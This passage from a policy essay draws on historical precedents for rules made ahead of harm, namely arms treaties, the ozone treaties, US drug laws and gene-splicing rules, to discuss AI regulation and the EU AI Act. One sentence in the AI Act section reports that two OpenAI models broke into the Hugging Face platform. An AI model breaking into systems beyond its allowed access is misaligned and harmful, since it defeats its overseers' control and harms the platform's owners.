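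Openness to inspection probably explains part of the difference. Any active member can visit an Antarctic station and see whether it is a military base, so a breach would bring a response before it gave anyone much advantage. Soviet scientists, by contrast, could work on smallpox for years inside a civilian institute. But inspection cannot be the whole explanation, because the laser protocol has none and has apparently held, and few armies seem to have wanted the weapon. An early ban on something that later becomes both valuable and easy to hide would need much stronger checks than any of these treaties has, except the Antarctic one.

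### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, are a harder case because the strongest armies want them now. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss them under the same treaty and consensus rule that had produced the laser protocol. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of them binding.

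UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on AI weapons by the end of 2026. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva open negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

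The five-day conference in November ended with much less. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting through the final night. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how supporters kept weakening the text to win over both countries. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

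Government experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, and because that decision also needs consensus, any one member can block it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion.

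In 1995 the one government that openly opposed a laser protocol changed its mind three weeks before the conference. Governments that oppose a ban on autonomous weapons are less likely to do the same. Blinding lasers are a single kind of weapon, and an army that gives them up can keep its other lasers, whereas autonomy can be added to almost any drone, missile or ship and is most useful where an enemy jams the radio link to a human operator. A ban would also be hard to verify, because the same drone can attack with or without human approval depending on its software. An inspector might not be allowed to see that software, and an army could change it after the visit.

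The chance to regulate these weapons in advance may also be disappearing. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to negotiate it outside the convention. Willing states did this with the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which they negotiated in just over a year and signed in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave because they wanted landmines for their own defence. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated in the same way could come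 sooner than one from Geneva, but it would not bind the two governments that resisted binding rules there.

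## The ozone treaties and action on a scientific forecast

Governments had little use for most of the weapons they banned in advance, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful. By the 1980s, companies used these cheap, non-toxic gases in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean computer chips. In 1987 governments nevertheless agreed to halve CFC use to protect the ozone layer. Some people cite this treaty as a response to a shock, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Others cite it as proof that governments can act on a forecast, and much of the argument depends on the dates of these events.

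### A theory and an aerosol ban

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. On 28 June 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that CFCs threatened this layer. Most gases break down or wash out in rain, but CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which starts a cycle of two reactions:

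Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule (O₃), and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to teaching notes from Columbia University. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

In 1977, before anyone had measured the predicted ozone loss, Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar rules. These binding rules rested on a theory. They were also fairly cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays, and many American consumers had already stopped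 buying aerosol cans.

### What governments knew when they signed

The first ozone treaty did not limit any chemical. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, adopted under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) on 22 March 1985, obliged members to take "appropriate measures", cooperate in research and exchange information. Negotiators had also tried to agree on a protocol limiting CFCs, but the United States and its allies wanted other countries to copy their aerosol bans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The conference therefore passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue the talks and call a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987".

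The ozone hole became public eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Existing models had predicted only small changes for at least another decade. Farman and his colleagues suggested that chlorine was responsible but could not prove it. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed that reactions on the particles of polar clouds made the chlorine unusually destructive. Other scientists suspected the solar cycle or changes in air currents.

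This dispute was still unresolved when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. An expedition was in Antarctica that month to test the rival explanations. Evidence of ozone loss elsewhere was even weaker. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), told a Senate committee that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years.

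Proof came in March 1988, six months after the signing. An international panel reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related gases had caused the Antarctic hole. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### The dispute over the ozone hole

Many accounts credit the ozone hole with making the treaty possible. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says its discovery "spurred on" the negotiators. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, write that the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its talks with industry and foreign governments. A post on The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the hole a warning shot but also stresses how much groundwork was already in place.

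Benedick disagrees. He says that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. He describes the treaty as "not a response to harmful developments or events, but rather preventive action". He gave this testimony 18 years later, and he had reason to favour a version in which diplomacy and science prevailed.

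Documents from the time support much of what he says. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a memo to the deputy secretary of state, listed the pressures on the administration. The Senate had just voted 80 to 2 for a prompt cut of at least half, and a pending court case could force the EPA to regulate American companies alone if the talks failed. The memo included the State Department's November 1986 request for authority to negotiate, whose released pages cite the chemistry and the long life of the gases but do not mention Antarctica.

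The internal fight over the American position was also about forecasts. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 projected deaths from skin cancer in the United States, and that another 30 per cent cut would prevent 78,700 more. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which published the analysis, reports that the advisers put the benefits of the first step at roughly 100 times its cost. Ronald Reagan overruled Hodel in June.

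The timetable also supports Benedick's view. The Vienna resolution set a target of 1987 before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, and governments kept to it. The discovery also did not persuade everyone. According to Benedick, the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole, and American chemical manufacturers paid for it instead.

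But the dates do not rule out that the hole influenced the treaty. Governments failed to agree on limits in March 1985 and succeeded thirty months later. The discovery of the hole, a large international assessment of ozone science, the American court case and a change of position by industry all came in between. *Protecting the ozone*, an article written soon after the signing, notes that publicity about the hole "added impetus" to the treaty even though its terms took no account of the hole. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in her book *Ozone Discourses* that the discovery made precaution politically acceptable, although the negotiators formally set the discovery aside.

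The ozone hole probably helped governments agree on deeper cuts than they would otherwise have accepted in 1987. It did not start the process, and nobody could point to people it had harmed. By the definitions used earlier, it was the discovery of a hidden danger. The Montreal Protocol therefore shows that binding rules do not require mass harm, but it is not a clean test of whether they require some alarming event. The aerosol bans of 1978 are a better test, and they suggest that inexpensive national rules, at least, do not require one.

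### Limits that members could tighten

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) at first required members to halve their consumption of five CFCs, not end it. They had to freeze it at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. They only had to freeze their consumption of three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The United States had sought an eventual reduction of up to 95 per cent.

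The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-12 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80. A country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could consume up to 8,000 a year from 1993 and 5,000 from 1998, and could choose which of the five gases to cut.

These limits turned out to be too weak. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before it passed a threshold that no model had predicted. Merely stabilising chlorine levels would have made the hole permanent. The negotiators had prepared for such errors. Expert panels had to review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. Members could then tighten the limits on listed gases by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total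 consumption of those gases. The new limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them, without new ratification. In 1990 members brought the 50 per cent cut forward to 1995 and scheduled a complete phase-out for 2000. In 1992 they moved the phase-out to 1996.

Governments agreed to cut CFCs by 50 per cent on the basis of a forecast, but agreed to eliminate them only after scientists had measured the damage. The first agreement still mattered, because it let governments adopt the second by a vote rather than a new treaty.

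Adding a new gas takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Chatham House notes that an American-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed.

The sequence of a framework treaty first and specific limits later deserves less credit than it often gets. The Vienna Convention came into force only on 22 September 1988, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990), a year after governments had signed the protocol that set the limits. Before then, the convention mainly provided a mandate and a schedule for further talks, not a legal obligation. The sequence also worked less well for climate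 change. Governments copied it in 1992, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first limits, and global emissions kept rising.

### Why countries and companies joined

A country outside the protocol could have gained by making CFCs while others cut back. In its *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), the US Department of State told American delegates to support trade rules that would remove this advantage and stop production from moving to non-members. The final text required members to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-members within a year after the protocol took effect, and to list products containing those gases for a later ban. As more countries joined, those outside lost access to more of the world market.

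Poorer countries had a different complaint. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". The 1987 text gave developing countries that used little CFC an extra ten years to comply, but promised help only in general terms. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that when Europe and the United States agreed to faster cuts in March 1989, developing countries objected to the cost of substitutes. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty, which both did by 1992.

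Industry had begun to change its position before the treaty. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs, which had opposed all controls, accepted a limit on future growth. If regulation was coming, these companies preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. The Option Space attributes much of the shift to profitable substitutes that DuPont had already developed, but this overstates how ready the substitutes were. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in June 1987 that companies could manage the first 20 per cent cut with existing products and processes, but would need new ones for the next 30 per cent. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division in 1988 describing "a billion-pound market" for alternatives. The treaty helped create that market by assuring companies that demand for CFCs would fall.

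The protocol has reached all four levels of success set out earlier. Its 198 members have phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. Azizi Search's *Ozone Layer Protection* reports projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

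Compliance was imperfect. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and Russia kept producing them after the 1996 deadline until foreign donors paid to close its plants in 2000. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11 in the air was declining more slowly than governments' reports implied. *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* describes a 2019 study that traced extra emissions to two Chinese provinces. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

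### What an AI rule could measure

Governments could adopt several of these mechanisms for AI without agreeing on a unit of measurement, including a framework treaty, scheduled expert reviews and payments to help poorer countries take part. Percentage cuts would require such a unit, and a trade ban would require goods that customs officers can identify.

The nearest AI equivalent to tonnes of CFCs is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. A compute limit would therefore need frequent revision to stay equally strict, and a process for revising it by binding vote, like the Montreal Protocol's, would be more useful than a fixed number.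 A trade ban could cover chips, but not copied weights or the use of a model over the internet.

AI also has no equivalent of the atmospheric monitoring that lets outsiders detect breaches of the ozone treaties. As Chatham House points out, most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities cannot see into, and chips that report how their owners use them do not yet exist at scale.

Rules against the misuse of AI by those who control it are even harder to express as a quantity, because political power has no agreed unit. They would have to consist of duties an inspector can check, such as letting outside auditors examine a model for hidden instructions, or requiring several officials to approve its use by the police or army. Members could add duties as evidence accumulated, but if a government met only some of them, no one could calculate what percentage of the protection remained.

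Producers' interests would also differ. DuPont could replace one gas with another and keep its customers, but a government or frontier developer that gives up unchecked control over powerful AI gets no substitute for it. The American companies' fear of rules that would bind only them may be the more useful precedent, since a similar fear could lead a developer facing strict laws at home to support a treaty that also restrains its foreign rivals.

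## National rules on medicines and gene splicing

Most binding rules on AI so far come from single countries, American states or the European Union, so domestic laws are a closer precedent than treaties. The US Congress tightened its control of medicines in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug had killed or maimed people. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists, a federal agency and one city restricted gene splicing before it had hurt anyone. Congress debated a national law on gene splicing but did not pass one.

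### A poisoned medicine and an unfinished bill

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly acted against products already on sale. In spring 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, organised a small group to write a stronger law. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the law professor David Cavers describes what followed as "a campaign of attrition". He had helped draft the bill, and admits that this makes him a biased judge.

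Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill in June 1933 and later admitted he had not read all of it. Makers of food, drugs and cosmetics opposed it, and most newspapers ignored it because they feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overrule limits on poisonous residues such as lead arsenate. The Senate passed a version in 1935, but a compromise failed in the House in 1936 by 190 votes to 70, because most members wanted the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FDA to police advertising. The Senate passed another version in 1937.

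In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was a poison normally used as antifreeze. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

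Selling a poisonous medicine without testing it was legal at the time. The FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because an elixir is supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. If the company had labeled it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

The bill before Congress might not have prevented the deaths either. According to Cavers, the earlier versions would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug, but only once it was on sale. The drafters had thought a general licensing system politically impossible. After the poisonings, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman wrote new provisions, and Congress added a version of Chapman's to the bill. A company now had to send the government its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods before selling a new drug. If officials did not object within 60 days, or 180 if they asked for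 more time, the company could sell the drug. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who later drafted drug legislation, said in an interview that this section came in "almost accidentally" (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974).

Much of the rest of the act covered cosmetics, medical devices and food standards, which had nothing to do with the poisonings. A separate law had already given control of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The apple growers kept objecting after the deaths, and on 1 June 1938 their allies got the House to pass a version that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators softened the provision, and President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June, about eight months after the deaths.

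The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits a public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a 2007 article on the act, calls this kind of account the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. Cavers, by contrast, thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, because the industries feared losing their customers' trust if they openly defeated it. He also thought most of the public never heard of the bill. Five months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

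People who already wanted a law seem to have used the disaster to push for it. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, cited it to argue that Congress should require all medicines to be safe. He pointed out that another drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years, and those slower injuries had not been enough to get the bill passed. The poisonings probably sped up a law that was coming anyway, but they also led to a requirement, absent from earlier drafts, to submit safety evidence before sale.

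### A price bill that became a drug safety law

The 1938 requirement helped keep thalidomide, a sedative, off the American market. When a company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide total at more than 10,000 cases. The United States had something closer to a near miss, with 17 known affected births, although about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in a trial that the government did not regulate.

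Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His bill would have increased competition, partly by changing the patent rules for prescription drugs. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of orphan drug policy, notes that the bill lacked enough support in the Senate. Thalidomide became front-page news in July 1962, and in October Congress passed a heavily revised bill without most of the measures on prices. The historian Richard McFadyen, who interviewed Ellenbogen, thinks there would probably have been no law without the tragedy, which is a stronger claim than Cavers makes about 1938.

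The best-known change in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Ellenbogen recalled that his department had been considering such a rule before Kefauver proposed it. Other provisions were more relevant to the disaster. The FDA's *Part III* lists stricter control over drug trials and a requirement that patients give informed consent. Congress also stopped companies from selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time. It gave the agency control over prescription drug advertising, which was part of what Copeland had fought for in the 1930s.

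In both cases the disaster prompted lawmakers to pass a bill that was already waiting, and much of the final text came from people who had worked on the subject for years. That is encouraging for the sponsors of the AI bills now waiting in Congress, but Kefauver's experience should worry some of them. Alarm over thalidomide got the provisions on safety and testing passed, but he lost most of what he had wanted on prices. If an AI disaster involved a biological weapon or a cyberattack, Congress might similarly pass a bill's provisions on accidents and misuse by outsiders and drop the checks on developers and the government itself.

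### A pause in gene splicing

By the early 1970s biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another to make recombinant DNA. They often used the bacterium E. coli, which lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that an altered strain might escape and spread disease or resistance to antibiotics. This was conjecture, because nobody had shown that a spliced bacterium could cause an epidemic. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, could at least describe the chemical reactions by which CFCs would destroy ozone.

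*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, traces the first gene-splicing rules to a June 1973 conference, where scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In July 1974 a panel under the biochemist Paul Berg called on researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. The panel also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to write guidelines. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers appear to have kept to it.

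In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most gene-splicing experiments could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each. An NIH committee turned this principle into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued on 23 June 1976.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory for organisms that scientists considered harmless, to P4, which required airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. Biological containment relied on bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The EK2 level required that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the spliced DNA in natural conditions. Riskier experiments needed a more secure laboratory, a weaker strain or both, and the guidelines prohibited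 a few experiments.

Universities had to comply with the guidelines because the NIH could withdraw their grants. Other federal agencies soon attached the same condition to their funding. A company that paid for its own research had no grant to lose, although Johnson reports that most companies complied voluntarily. The guidelines were therefore not a binding rule as defined at the start, but they had more force than a pledge. This method works where the government pays for most of the research. Frontier developers rely mainly on private money, so a government would need another way to secure compliance, such as attaching conditions to its own purchases of AI.

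### A binding rule in one city

Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, set the country's first legally binding limits on gene splicing. In June 1976 a local newspaper reported the plan under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard", and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of the university, called a public hearing. According to *Current Opinion*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine critical of the research, the council voted 5 to 4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended it by three months.

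The council also appointed a board of citizens to study the question. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously decided that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. On 7 February 1977 the council adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every experiment in the city, whoever funded it. It banned the most hazardous experiments and created a committee that could inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that when the council extended the rules in 1981, Councillor Sandra Graham argued that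 "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves". The ordinance is still in the city code, and Cambridge has become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

Cambridge adopted this ordinance although there had been no accident or near miss. People were alarmed by a conjecture from scientists and a newspaper story about a planned building. Cambridge is therefore better evidence than the Montreal Protocol against the claim that binding rules need an alarming event. But the ordinance covered only one city, and laboratories could do most of what they wanted once they met its conditions.

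### Why Congress passed nothing

A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could extend the guidelines to all research. Members of the 95th Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one approach was to stop all the research until someone had assessed the risks. The main Senate bill, from Edward Kennedy, and the main House bill both got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

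One obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge, which The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* (June 1978) describes as the source of most of the controversy. Scientists also turned against legislation. Reason's article from the time, *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, reports that several originators of the guidelines had decided by April 1977 that they had greatly overstated the danger. That June, 137 scientists at the annual conference that had raised the alarm four years earlier signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill.

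An accident in those two years might well have pushed one of the bills through, as the poisonings did in 1938. None happened, and support for a law weakened along with the evidence of danger. The companies' voluntary compliance also made a law seem less urgent.

### Rules that could be loosened

Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, had chosen guidelines over formal regulations partly because they would be easier to change. But he admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the first version contained no procedure for revision and stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while the science moved on. He also regretted that its drafters had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, was to start an epidemic.

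The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments and set out how the NIH could make further changes, including abolishing the rules if they were no longer needed. In January 1980 the agency relaxed the requirements for some work with the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the strain. Two committee members proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

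The feared harms had not appeared, but the precautions might have prevented them, so that alone would have been a weak reason to relax the rules. Studies showing that E. coli K-12 survives and spreads poorly were a better reason. No epidemic followed as the restrictions were lifted, which suggests that the original danger was small.

A precautionary rule is easier to accept if those it restrains can expect it to be loosened when the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Cambridge's ordinance followed any later change in the NIH guidelines, although the city's own committee had to approve experiments that moved to a lower level of containment. But flexibility was not enough in Congress. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a subcommittee memo by Zimmerman, describes the House bill as only a two-year interim measure, and the bill still failed.

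This approach suits some AI rules better than others. Researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, and a regulator could relax a restriction if repeated tests showed that it did not. Nobody can run a similar test of whether a government would abuse an AI system it fully controlled. Years without abuse might mean that a rule restraining the government was working, and that same government would be the one asking to remove it.

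### The charge of self-regulation

Critics said at the time that the Asilomar scientists had regulated themselves so that nobody else would. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law journal article, recounts Kennedy's complaint that they "were making public policy" in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest, because it would regulate research that it also paid for.

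Some of the record supports the critics. Fredrickson writes that he issued the guidelines quickly in part because opponents were threatening local bans, and that guidelines would better protect scientists' chance to continue their experiments. Scientists then lobbied against the bills that would have given the rules legal force. But the researchers who called for the moratorium in 1974 gave up experiments they wanted to do when Congress had no bill to regulate them. The NIH also opened its committee's meetings to the public and, in December 1978, added 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

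The stronger criticism is that the scientists ignored deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided against prohibiting the use of gene splicing to develop biological weapons, on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention already did so, but the Soviet Union had been violating that convention for years.

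## AI laws already adopted without a catastrophe

Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws on the most capable AI models, and the Council of Europe has opened an AI treaty for signature, all without a prior AI disaster. These measures apply more widely than Cambridge's rules on gene splicing, which covered one city. They refute the strict claim that governments never bind powerful actors without a prior disaster, but only if the rules stop a developer or a government from doing something it wants to do. Many of the provisions require only disclosure, and lawmakers have postponed or cut back several of the others.

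### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. It would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and regulate "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The act was partly a response to harms that had already happened. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Dutch members of the European Parliament cited the scandal during the negotiations.

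The original proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Governments were already discussing how to include them when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity made the gap hard to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties that November, partly to protect European start-ups, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August.

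ChatGPT had not caused mass harm, but its release showed many people at once what the technology could do, much as foreign weapons tests did before some nuclear agreements. The rules on general-purpose models are therefore good evidence that binding rules can be adopted without mass harm, but weaker evidence that they can be adopted without any startling event.

### Duties and penalties for frontier developers

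Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 calculations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document how the model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do harm on a very large scale. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

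Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act.

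The duties began in August 2025, although CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* notes that existing tools have until 2027 to comply fully. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the powers described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, have independent experts examine the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

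The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that 34 staff worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

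The AI Act goes beyond disclosure, because it requires developers to reduce risks and lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market. Its main gap is its scope. It applies to companies that place models on the European market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American developer that kept its strongest model for its own use in the United States would probably escape these duties, even though secret internal use is one way a company could gain power over everyone else.

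The act also restrains governments somewhat. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, a practice several governments wanted to keep. Police may still use it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. But the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would do little to stop a government from building automated forces that answer only to its leader.

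### A postponement and a new ban

On 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the European Union postponed them with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems such as those that screen job applicants now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

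The official reason for postponing the high-risk duties was late preparation. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and many governments had not set up their regulators. According to 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their national contact point would be by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Companies had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

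The 16-month delay lets companies bring to market more high-risk systems that may never have to comply. A system already on sale when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The European Union extended this exemption to every later unit of the same model.

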